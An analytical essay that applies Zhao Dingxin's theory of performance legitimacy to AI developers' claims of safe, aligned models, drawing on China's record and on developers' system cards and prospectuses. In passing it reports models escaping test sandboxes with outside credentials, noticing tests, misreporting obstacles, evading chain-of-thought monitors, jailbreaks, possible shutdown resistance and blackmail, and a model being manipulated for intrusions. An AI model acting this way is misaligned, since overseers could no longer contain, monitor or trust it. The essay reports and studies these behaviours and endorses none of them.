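# The performance legitimacy trap and AI developers' claims of safe and aligned models

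## Zhao Dingxin's argument about governments that live by results

Legitimacy is people's belief that whoever holds power over them has the right to exercise it. Performance legitimacy is the kind that a power-holder, usually a government, gains by delivering results such as rising incomes or public order. Scholars discuss it mostly in connection with China, where the Communist Party holds no competitive national elections and communism has lost most of its believers. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin argues that a government in this position is insecure however well it governs. It has to make promises that people can check, each success raises their expectations, and a failure puts its right to rule in doubt. Zhao's argument may also apply to AI developers, who ask the public to trust them for the results they promise.

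### Three grounds for a right to rule

Zhao's most compact version of the argument is Zhao Dingxin (2012), *當今中國會不會發生革命* ("Will There Be a Revolution in China Today?"), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. He starts from the puzzle that the party's leaders seemed as anxious about revolution as ever, even though China's economy had grown for three decades, ordinary people lived far better than before, and the government put great effort into keeping order. The leaders were rumoured online to be reading Alexis de Tocqueville's book on the French Revolution.

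Since the 1970s, Western scholars of revolution had judged how secure a state was by three capacities: an efficient bureaucracy, the ability to draw social elites into the system, and the ability to reach down into society through transport, communications and police. By these measures the Soviet Union and its allies looked secure, and specialists still called them stable in the 1980s, shortly before most of them fell. Zhao thinks the specialists left out what people believe about their rulers. He compares the three capacities to hardware and legitimacy to software, and argues that a state needs both.

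Zhao argues that a state can seek legitimacy in only three ways. Ideological legitimacy rests on a system of values that the public widely believes in, performance legitimacy on the state's capacity to provide public goods, and procedural legitimacy on a generally accepted way of selecting leaders, which today mostly means elections. These are ideal types, the sociologist's term for pure cases that help to sort the mixed cases of real life. Zhao keeps the same three types in his 2026 book, *Politics of Legitimacy*. Max Weber's older and more famous typology (traditional, charismatic and legal-rational authority) does not include performance as a separate type.

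Every government mixes the three types of legitimacy, though in a given period one tends to dominate and shape the character of the state. Zhao argues that in China, communist ideology had decayed, the party had found no widely accepted values to replace it, and the leaders had not come to office by a procedure that most people recognised. Performance was therefore the most important ground left for their legitimacy, and perhaps the only one.

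### How success turns into danger

Every government must settle disputes, keep order and defend the country, or it will soon collapse. Zhao uses the term "performance legitimacy" only when leaders pursue achievements beyond these basic tasks to earn the right to lead.

Zhao argues that a government that ties its legitimacy to performance makes concrete promises and must find a way to keep them. If it does, people's desires grow and they ask for more. The government must adopt these larger demands as its new targets and act on some of them immediately. Eventually it cannot keep a promise, and a crisis of legitimacy follows at once. Zhao had made the same point in English three years earlier, in an article on the Mandate of Heaven, the ancient Chinese doctrine that a ruler who governs badly forfeits his right to the throne. *Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the magazine The Politic, quotes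 him from that article calling this form of legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises".

Zhao's argument depends heavily on the claim that success raises demands, which he asserts more than he proves. Eaton and Hasmath (2020), in *Economic Legitimation in a New Era*, make a similar point, drawing on earlier research from China and the post-Soviet countries. That research suggests that growth and rising household incomes cannot legitimise a government for long, partly because the benchmarks by which citizens judge economic results keep moving. The Politic's essay adds a different mechanism, taken from the political scientist Yuchao Zhu. As a government becomes more open and accountable, its citizens see more of its mistakes, so governing better can make further legitimacy harder to earn.

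A sceptic could object that a long run of good results might leave people with a loyalty that survives a bad year, which Zhao's sequence does not allow for. The objection has some force, because the sequence describes only what people demand of a government next, not how they feel about it over decades. The surveys discussed below try, in part, to measure whether Chinese citizens have built up this kind of loyalty.

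Zhao distinguishes three means by which governments pursue performance legitimacy, and thinks all of them unreliable. Leading economic development is the most familiar. Its weakness is simple: no state can guarantee high growth for ever. Stirring up nationalist feeling is another. A government that keeps playing up international crises in peacetime makes its surroundings more hostile and breeds extreme nationalists at home, and Zhao fears that the two together push a country towards war. (In his 2026 book he nonetheless describes mass nationalism in China since Mao as weakly developed.)

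The remaining means is to present officials as moral examples to the people. All states have some corrupt officials. Where a government's right to rule does not depend on their virtue, a court can convict the offender and the matter can end there. But if the rulers claim their position because they and their officials are good people, each bribe undermines that claim, and a problem the law could have handled becomes a political one that weakens the foundation of the state. Zhao supports the point with India, where he thinks inequality and corruption are as serious as in China and in many respects clearly worse, yet few people expect a revolution. Corruption alone therefore does not explain the danger, which depends on whether the state has based its right to rule on its officials' virtue.

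China's leaders have since relied more heavily on officials' good character to justify their rule. Patricia Thornton's *Lying Flat-ism* describes how Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, demanded visible zeal from officials as well as honesty. In 2015 the top prosecuting body announced that it would punish inaction as severely as corruption, and the prosecutors' own newspaper admitted that some officials with something to hide now spent their days in panic and got nothing done. The political scientist Iza Ding argues, as The Diplomat (2022) reports, that street-level officials who face intense public scrutiny but lack the means to solve a problem put on a show of hard work instead, which she calls performative governance. When a government offers good character as a reason to obey it, citizens can also check its officials' manners. One official in Hubei was punished for an ill-tempered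 reply to an online complaint.

Zhao calls it a paradox that the economy and living standards had improved to the envy of the world while society drifted towards revolution. He also describes a vicious circle. The better the government governs, the more people ask of it. To prevent unrest, it takes charge of everything that might cause trouble, which leaves it with more problems to solve and turns social problems into political ones.

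Zhao argues that money makes matters worse by making leaders short-sighted, since they come to think it can solve anything, and by surrounding the state with people who have a stake in it but no loyalty to it. He points to officials whose spouses and children hold residence rights or citizenship abroad. In his account, the loss of a shared ideology also leaves the government without a good reply to critics. If it punishes them, it loses moral standing and they become heroes, but if it tolerates them, others learn that making a fuss works. Censorship does not help much, because people who distrust the official news look for rumours.

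In his 2012 article, Zhao writes of a paradox (悖論) and a vicious circle (惡性循環), but never uses the Chinese word for "trap" (陷阱). "Performance legitimacy trap" is still a convenient label, and it suits his argument about success, since a government gets deeper into the trap by doing well. But the label may suggest too strongly that there is no way out. Zhao thinks there is one, though he doubts that China's leaders will take it.

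### What elections and vague promises do

Zhao's comparison with elections shows the way out of this trap most clearly. He adapts a Chinese saying that an official who does nothing for the people should go home and sell sweet potatoes. A leader who governs badly could be sent home at any moment under performance legitimacy, but under procedural legitimacy he at least finishes his term. As long as voters think the election was fair, poor results do not affect his right to office.

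Elections also separate the government from the political system. Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed after the Watergate scandal, but the American constitution survived. Where the same people embody both, as in China, it is hard to judge the government without judging the regime. Zhao adds that voters who can choose a replacement have less reason to unite in revolt. He also thinks leaders can tolerate criticism when it does not threaten the whole order, and that free speech and free association then split society into groups that keep one another in check.

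Zhao thinks elections stabilize a state only when the competing parties share basic values. In Germany before the Second World War, the Communists, the Nazis and the Social Democrats did not, and both the Communists and the Nazis meant to use elections to take permanent control of the state. Zhao considers a state most stable when it has both a shared ideology and elections. He concedes that the absence of shared values in China gives its rulers a partial moral excuse for not holding elections, but he thinks that waiting lets social conflicts build up and makes a peaceful transition harder.

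Zhao also argues that an ideology gives a state firmer support the closer it lies to ordinary human motives and the harder its promises are to disprove. Religion does best because nobody can check a promise of paradise, though it brings continuing conflict between religious authorities and governments that have to be practical, as in Iran. Zhao's secular example is the American idea of a land of opportunity. Success confirms it, and failure can be blamed on a lack of effort. Communism fits ordinary human motives poorly, and people can see when its promise of a better society on earth has not been kept.

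The Mao years complicate this argument. According to The Politic's essay, Zhao wrote in 2009 that the party kept a high level of legitimacy under Mao even though its programmes brought economic disaster. A checkable promise can therefore survive events that contradict it, because believers can excuse failures until they stop believing. In 2012, Zhao speculated that elections held under party rule in Mao's time might have saved the ideology, because voters would have blamed the government of the day for straying from communism rather than blaming communism itself. His cases suggest that a government's legitimacy can be protected from failure by a promise that nobody can test or by a procedure that directs blame at particular people.

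### Huntington's performance dilemma

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington saw danger in a reliance on results before Zhao did. *The Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991), a study of the countries that became democracies after 1974, has a section called "Declining Legitimacy and the Performance Dilemma". *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991), a journal article from the same lectures as the book, gives the background. By his count, at least 30 countries had made the change by 1990, and he named five main causes. One was that, once democratic values were widely accepted, authoritarian governments depended on successful performance and then failed economically or in war. Another was the economic growth of the 1960s, which raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class.

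Political scientists usually combine these two causes into a dilemma. An authoritarian government loses its claim to rule if it fails to deliver results, but if it succeeds, its people come to want to rule themselves. The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* presents a version of this idea. It reports surveys from across Asia in which people who hold traditional values tend to grant their government more legitimacy, whatever its type. Governments that want to be judged as performing well must modernise, which erodes those values.

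Zhao and Huntington agree that a government whose legitimacy depends on results is weakened when it fails to deliver them, but they disagree about the effects of success. In Huntington's account, success produces educated, middle-class citizens who want a say in government. The government could raise incomes indefinitely and still lose legitimacy, because people now demand something it cannot grant without becoming a different kind of government. In Zhao's account, success leads citizens to want more of what they have already received, and sooner, but not necessarily a vote. The government loses legitimacy only when it can no longer meet these rising expectations.

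Education and class structure change over a generation, whereas the public demands Zhao describes can rise between one policy and the next. Huntington was explaining transitions to democracy, while Zhao expects upheaval and, as his German example suggests, is not confident that democracy would follow. Huntington's dilemma also applies to authoritarian governments. He thought democracies depended less on results, though a long failure to provide prosperity or order could undermine even them. Zhao thinks modern states in general rely heavily on performance, and he sees this as one reason democracy spread, since states needed elections to offset the instability of that reliance. His argument therefore concerns the basis of a power's legitimacy, and its form of government matters only insofar as it affects that basis.

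### The record in China

Zhao developed the theory partly from the protests of 1989, so they illustrate it more than they test it. Over 100,000 students in Beijing began the movement that spring, and Zhao explains it in *The Power of Tiananmen* (2001). He interviewed 70 participants and analyzed the ecology of student life, the language of the protest, public opinion and the legitimacy of the state. According to a review in The China Quarterly, also titled *The Power of Tiananmen* (2004), the book's central argument is that an idealistic but disillusioned intelligentsia faced a regime that had outlived its ideology and was losing legitimacy. Students and officials then misread each other repeatedly, until the dispute became a moral one in which neither side could back down.

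The loss of ideology fits the theory well, since Zhao judges that most urban Chinese no longer believed in communism by the mid-1980s. The misreadings fit it less well, because they suggest that although a weak claim to rule made the crisis possible, accident and misjudgment played a large part in causing it.

In 2012 Zhao thought another revolution was possible but not close. Among his six reasons was economic growth, since China was still the fastest-growing large economy and could keep some performance legitimacy as long as that lasted. Minority regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang were restive, but their populations were too small to do to China what the national republics had done to the Soviet Union. Liberal intellectuals had lost the moral authority they enjoyed in the 1980s because of America's recession and unpopular foreign policy. Intellectuals also lived better and had more outlets,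 which made them more patient and more divided.

The other two reasons concern how the system handled discontent. Local protests were frequent, and Zhao thought they helped the regime by letting off pressure. Beijing left them to local governments and punished local officials when protests got out of hand, so protesters blamed corrupt officials rather than the central leadership. The top leaders could also serve no more than two five-year terms, which removed people the public had grown tired of. In their afterword (*編後語*), the journal's editors called the crisis of legitimacy a sword of Damocles but agreed that revolution was some way off, since scattered protests would first have to grow into organised social movements.

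At least two of the six supports, economic growth and leadership succession, have since weakened. Growth had averaged about 10 percent a year for three decades but had slipped to 7.4 percent by October 2012. Foreign Affairs (2023) puts the official figure for 2022 at three percent and says the true one was probably lower. It also reports that the property market and local finances were on the edge of collapse and that the population had fallen for the first time in six decades, according to official figures. It concludes that China's rulers could no longer safely rely on the economy for their legitimacy, though it says a rebound might lift growth above five percent in 2023. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi, who became the party's general secretary in late 2012, still held that post a decade later.

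China's "zero COVID" policy, which aimed to stamp out every outbreak, came close to a test of Zhao's argument, and Thornton's account of it follows his sequence most of the way. The policy worked at first. In 2021 the economy had its best growth in a decade, the virus had largely spared the population, and official media began to mock foreign governments for "lying flat", a slang term for giving up. In a 2022 survey, most Chinese citizens took the early handling of the pandemic as evidence of their country's global rise. But new variants spread, Shanghai spent more than a month that spring in a hard lockdown, and at the end of November protests broke out in 39 cities. Some protesters called for Xi to go. Within weeks the government relaxed the policy and then dropped it.

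Concrete promise, success, louder claims, failure and protest all appear in the order Zhao describes, but one step does not match. The protesters of November 2022 wanted the government to stop what it had been supplying, not to supply more of it. They objected to the burden that keeping the promise placed on them, a possibility that Zhao's sequence does not include. This gap matters because a government can lose support by keeping a promise too long as well as by breaking it.

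The episode does support his warning about polls. Survey researchers had found that Chinese people approved of their government far more than Westerners did of theirs, and concluded that the regime was stable. Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate*, cites the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who found that support in China was among the highest of all places with comparable data, however he measured it. Zhao accepts such findings but rejects the conclusion, because approval can swing by many points in a few months. Such swings do little harm in the West, where the political system rests on more than approval of the government, but in China a marked fall could set off large-scale unrest. Perry also distinguishes support from legitimacy, since a person may approve of leaders and their programmes without thinking that they have a moral right to rule. High survey scores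 therefore do not show the store of loyalty that the sceptic's objection depends on.

Still, the regime has survived slow growth, a failed flagship policy and open calls for its leader's removal. How much this hurts Zhao's claim that a broken promise immediately brings on a crisis depends on what "crisis" means. If it means that people publicly question the rulers' right to rule, the claim fits November 2022, when such a crisis quickly followed the policy's failure. If it means that the regime comes close to falling, the claim looks wrong, because that did not happen. Zhao also concluded in 2012 that the danger of revolution would always be present unless the nature of the state changed, but no number of quiet years can refute a claim about permanent danger.

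Zhao's later work helps explain why. In *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, Yang Hongxing and Zhao (2015) argue that the Chinese state has to change course quickly when its policies backfire, because its legitimacy rests mainly on performance, and that it can do so because it has great autonomy from society. They were writing about economic success, but the abandonment of zero COVID fits their account. Dependence on performance makes failure dangerous, but it also pushes the government to correct its failures. A power-holder that can freely reverse its policies overnight may stay in the trap for a long time without harm.

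The other explanations of the regime's survival mostly challenge Zhao's premise that performance was nearly all it had.

Repression is the most obvious of them. The army ended the protests of 1989. A column in The Edge Singapore credits the party's next two decades in power to growth and a firm grip on finance and state firms, and says that Xi then re-imposed authoritarian social control. Thornton gives a smaller example from 2021, when a young man's post in praise of lying flat went viral and disappeared from the internet within weeks, along with a discussion group of nearly 10,000 active members. Fear could keep people from protesting even after they stop believing in the government. Zhao would then be right about legitimacy but wrong about what follows from losing it, although he would answer that the Soviet Union also had police and still collapsed.

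Nationalism and ideology may also matter more than Zhao allowed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that since 1949 the party has balanced promises of material benefits with ideational ones, to varying degrees. Xi has worked on the ideational side. According to *30 Years After Tiananmen* (2019), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, he reads 1989 as a lesson in how regimes decay and has responded with campaigns against corruption, stricter ideological discipline and a selective revival of traditional culture. The Foreign Affairs essay describes a turn to law. Thornton sees a turn from performance to ideological purity and personal loyalty, and thinks it has made officials timid. These efforts show that the leaders want a new basis for their rule, as Zhao's theory would predict, but not that the public has accepted one.

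The best evidence for a rival explanation, based on governance procedures, comes from Birney's *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* (2017), which used a 2012 national survey of 2,300 people in 80 localities. She asked about experiences as well as opinions, because a cheerful respondent may praise both the government and its procedures without one view causing the other. Open local elections and channels for making suggestions were associated with greater trust in neighbourhood leaders. The 23 percent of respondents who reported recent exposure to corruption tended to trust neighbourhood and provincial leaders less and to be more willing to sign petitions or demonstrate. So people in China care how officials govern as well as what they deliver, and some of the party's standing rests on modest procedures.

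However, Birney found no evidence that procedures affected trust in the national leadership, which is what Zhao's argument is about. Her result fits his remark about corrupt officials and the emperor. Anger at corruption stops at the provincial level, at least at first, and the centre can present itself as the judge of its own subordinates. It did so in the pandemic. By mid-April 2020 Hubei had punished more than 3,000 party members and officials for failures in epidemic control, and after the policy collapsed the centre tried to blame lazy local officials. Subordinates who can take the blame protect a power-holder from blame for its failures, even without elections or a creed.

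None of these explanations alone accounts for the whole record, and the evidence for repression is hard to weigh because frightened people may not answer surveys honestly. Zhao's claim that performance was perhaps the party's only basis for rule was too strong. His account of why results are a poor basis holds up better, though it should allow that a government may escape the crisis if it can change course quickly or shift blame to lower officials.

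### Four conditions for the trap

The four conditions below are reconstructed from Zhao's argument so that it can be used to test other cases. He does not list them himself and might not accept all of them.

1. The power-holder stakes its authority on results. Everyone expects a government to keep the streets safe, and that expectation is not enough. Zhao's government goes further and offers its achievements as the reason why it should be in charge. The evidence to look for is a statement by the power-holder that links the two.

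2. The public can check the promise. This comes from the contrast between paradise and communism. What counts is whether outsiders can see a failure for themselves, without relying on the power-holder to report it. A vague promise, or one about the distant future, does not meet the condition.

3. Demands rise with success. People must ask for more, or judge more strictly, because earlier promises came good. This is the hardest condition to establish. Zero COVID shows how easily a demand of a different kind, such as anger at the cost of a policy, can pass for a rising one, so the evidence has to show a higher standard on the same matter after a success.

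4. The power-holder has no other accepted basis for its authority. Elections, shared values or any other ground that the public recognises would break the link between a failure and a loss of the right to decide. Perry's distinction supplies the test. After a failure, critics may say that the decision was bad, or that someone else should have the power to make it. India's corruption scandals mostly produce the first complaint, and Zhao fears that China's produce the second.

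Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the fourth is the most disputed, even for China. It is also the most important for distinguishing the trap from ordinary disappointment. A power-holder that meets only the first three will have angry constituents and may lose an election or much goodwill, as elected governments often do, but people will still accept that somebody in its position has the right to decide.

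## What AI developers promise, and what their authority rests on

A company that trains a large AI model also decides how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, how it handles disputed subjects and what it may do on a user's computer. Whether Zhao's four conditions apply to such a company depends on what it has promised and why it thinks it has the right to make these decisions.

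### Helpful, honest and harmless

The standard formula for an "aligned" AI, that it is helpful, honest and harmless, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, choosing the words because they were easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, does not overstate its abilities, and is calibrated, so that it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure. A harmless one does not offend or discriminate, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

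Askell and colleagues said they were not claiming to have reached this goal. They also warned that the three aims conflict, for instance when a user wants help hurting somebody, and that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures. Deployers would therefore have to take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. So the developer both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

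"Harmless" is an odd promise under Zhao's account. It is vague, like the promises he thought safest, but the evidence is public, since anyone can save a chatbot's answer and share it. Critics can then judge the answer by their own standards of harm, and the developer has no agreed definition to cite in reply.

In 2021, "unbiased" was not one of the three words but came under harmlessness, as a rule against discrimination, including by "subtext or bias". Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported on models that Anthropic had trained with people's ratings of answers. It raised the concern that the method might align models only "on the surface" and leave harmful biases underneath. It found that the trained models' gender bias closely tracked that of the language models they had started from, which suggests that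 the training left much of it in place. Bias has since become a separate item in Anthropic's standard safety tests. In public argument, "unbiased" has also come to mean politically neutral. A model can meet one standard without meeting the other, and developers now try to measure both.

The use of "aligned" has changed even more. In 2021 the researchers used it for a goal they said they had not reached. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists the November 5, 2026 launch of its product GPT-6 Cyber on its *Safety* news page under the headline "Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents", which is too short to include the reservations of 2021. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps.

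### What developers claim now

Developers' public claims fall into several kinds, which differ in what would make them false. An outcome claim describes how a model behaves. Developers publish a report on each new model's abilities, tests and risks. In the summary of one such report, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic wrote, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The sentence describes Anthropic's search, so it would still be true if an outsider found such a jailbreak the next day. Anthropic included other hedges in the summary. It reported mixed results on the standard safety tests compared with the previous model, and it now put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low", because recent incidents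 in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Ordinary users see a much shorter hedge, the notice in the ChatGPT and Claude chat windows that the assistant can make mistakes.

Developers take less risk when they claim only that a model or its protections are better than earlier ones. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, OpenAI said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this alongside problems OpenAI admitted in the same document. Resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during development, and OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response. Both new models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it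 answers.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because safeguards are the controls around a model, and OpenAI could strengthen them while the model itself became harder to monitor. But a reader who took "strongest safeguards yet" to mean "safest model yet" would have been wrong. Comparisons also set the standard for the next release. A company that announces an improvement every few months helps create the rising demands Zhao describes, even before the public has asked for anything.

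When a developer publishes a measured rate, others can quote it back. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). In most scenarios, the model could succeed only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox "in 3.1% of scenarios", compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

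The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent could reflect better conduct, a better ability to recognise tests, or both. The new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Besides the lower figure, Anthropic cites monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

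Process pledges are promises about what the developer will do, regardless of how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, consists largely of such pledges. OpenAI is to "contain models in sandboxed environments" during research, test a model's alignment and monitor its behaviour closely when its own staff use it, and protect against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI calls this "defense in depth", which is itself a hedge, because a company that could rely on alignment would have little need for the other layers. Anthropic's former pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short was also a process pledge. Only the company's own conduct can break such a pledge, not a bad answer from a chatbot. The public rarely sees that conduct and usually learns of a breach from the company itself, a leak or an outside inspector.

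Finally, some claims concern the company's character. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, its founders told investors that it was "a deeply values-driven organization", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to a "different approach from that of a typical company". Zhao had a similar fear about governments that present their officials as moral examples. A safety failure that might pass for bad engineering at another firm looks like hypocrisy at a company that sells itself on its values. Anthropic seems aware of this risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the filing lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among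 the company's risks.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts 93 pages of risks in that 335-page filing, including the possibility that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. The length alone does not mean much, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News, and such warnings help protect a company from shareholders who might later sue. Still, Boston 25 News found only 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's comparable filing.

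Developers do hedge their claims, often candidly, but they tend to put the claim in the headline and the hedge in a system card or prospectus, which few chatbot users will open. Most users can therefore believe that a developer promised perfection when it never did.

### How companies write about safety

The most systematic study of this writing is *What is Safety?*, by De, Lima and Zou (2026). They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots were among the most widely used. For each company, they ran a Google search of its website for seven words (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility) and took the top 25 results, excluding duplicates, broken pages, marketing and anything written by outsiders. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research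 documents.

The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading a text closely to see how it makes some arrangements of power seem natural. Two of them drew up a list of themes, tested it on sample documents, revised it, and repeated the process. One of the two then coded the whole set.

Their main finding is that the companies wrote freely about responsibility for preventing future harm but were vague about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that has already happened. The companies divided responsibility among themselves, governments, civil society and users. They welcomed regulation but wanted it narrow. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

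The companies also described safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI, writing when GPT-4 was its latest model, said there was "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not foresee every use or abuse. De and colleagues conclude that emphasizing unpredictability gave the companies leeway for failures. This matters for the comparison with Zhao's governments, because a promise to keep learning is very hard to break when each failure can be treated as a lesson. If the public accepted this account of safety, the condition that people can check the promise would hold only weakly, and much of the trap would disappear.

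De and colleagues cannot say whether the public does accept it, because they read documents and did not ask anyone how they understood them. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and that corporate language changes fast. Their corpus also predates the system cards and the share prospectus of 2026, in which developers report specific failures far more openly than the study would suggest. I think leeway is not always an excuse, since a company that truly cannot predict how people will use its product ought to tell them so.

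### Why some failure is certain

Simple arithmetic supports OpenAI's remark about the limits of the lab. If each answer a model gives has a chance r of being harmful, then n answers will include rn harmful ones on average. If the answers are also independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful and the model gives a billion answers a day. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The model would then give about a thousand harmful answers a day, and the chance of a day without any would be roughly e^(−1,000), which is effectively zero. To have a 50% chance of avoiding harmful answers for a day, the developer would need to cut the rate to about one in 1.4 billion, and for a year, to about one in 530 billion.

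The independence assumption is wrong in practice because failures cluster. Once one user finds a flaw, thousands of others can exploit it, and a well-built model may go for days without a failure and then fail many times at once. Clustering makes failure-free days more likely than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the expected number of failures, and failures that arrive together are easier to notice.

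By the same arithmetic, a developer can improve and still look worse. If r falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, the number of harmful answers doubles. The public will see those answers even as the developer quotes the lower rate. If only one harmful answer in a thousand reached the news, the assumed model would still be in the news every day.

Failures accumulate faster with agents, because each task involves many steps and the rates in tests are much higher. At the 3.1 percent escape rate that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2, the chance of at least one escape in 100 independent attempts would be about 96 percent. That rate comes from a sandbox built to be escapable, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows how quickly a small risk adds up over repeated attempts.

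A developer that promised literal harmlessness would therefore break its promise every day, but it could keep a promise about its failure rate. As with corruption in Zhao's argument, inevitable failure endangers only a power-holder whose authority depends on not failing.

### Why developers think they should decide

Developers seldom say outright that good results give them the right to decide. Anthropic comes closest in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where it writes that Fable's strong safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". A serious failure of those safeguards would remove the justification for the release, but it would not by itself show that someone else should have made the decision.

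AI developers more commonly base their authority on expertise. In a document that De and colleagues quote, OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Authority based on expertise can survive many failures. A surgeon can keep her licence after a patient dies, but an outside body granted that licence and can take it away. No American body does the same for AI developers. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with outside advisers, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member.

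AI developers' authority depends least on results where it rests on law and ownership. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the values and conduct it wants from the model, gives the company's official processes the final say over Claude's oversight. Anthropic explains there that this priority comes from the laws and norms that currently make it responsible for the model, not from any special virtue or wisdom of its own. That is a far more modest claim than the one in the founders' letter to investors. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above users'. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also listed protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as one of its aims. In business the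 phrase often means the public tolerance a firm needs to keep operating, so OpenAI recognises that legal ownership may not be enough.

Anthropic has added a check to its ownership structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that helps it keep to its public mission. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in control through a special class of share. On this reading, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and the trust would take over only after enough founders had left.

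The remaining basis for a developer's authority is its mission. OpenAI has written that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary fails in that duty. Humanity did not appoint OpenAI and has no obvious way to dismiss it. In Zhao's terms, OpenAI's claim appeals to shared values, and it can support the company's authority only among people who share those values and believe that the company acts on them.

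Executives have been blunter in interviews. In November 2025, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. He answered that no one had, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Two months earlier, Altman had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he himself was the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules. Google thought self-regulation worked in the vast majority of cases, but conceded that for some uses of AI, leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic".

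These answers only partly meet Zhao's conditions. Developers mostly base their authority on law, knowledge and purpose, and use results as evidence that they have the knowledge and serve the purpose. Their authority therefore depends less directly on results than the Communist Party's right to rule depends on growth. But their leaders admit that no accepted procedure chose them. If the public rejects the purpose and distrusts the experts, developers can appeal only to ownership, which determines who may legally decide but gives everyone else little reason to welcome that arrangement.

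### The objection that companies are not states

Critics of comparing AI developers to states have a strong case. A state taxes, polices and imprisons people, most of whom cannot easily leave, while an AI developer sells a service that customers can replace with a competitor's within an hour. No developer has claimed a right to rule anybody. When a carmaker recalls a faulty model, people may stop buying its cars, but they do not question its right to design them. On this view, the word "legitimacy" adds nothing that "reputation" does not already cover.

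The carmaker is a less helpful example because public authorities set safety standards for cars and can order recalls. This is partly why people do not question a carmaker's right to design cars. When outsiders accept that someone else sets the limits, a company's failures remain commercial problems and do not raise doubts about its authority.

Customers can leave a developer, but some of the people its models affect cannot. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans. The applicant did not choose the system and cannot switch to another one. This is only a partial counterexample, since an employer or a bank chose the system and is the natural target for a complaint. Misuse is a more direct one, because cancelling a subscription does not protect its victims. Anthropic says in its prospectus,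 as NDTV Profit reports, that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, with a few successes.

The same applies even more to the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic describes to investors. Investors who dislike those risks can choose not to buy the shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to everybody else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

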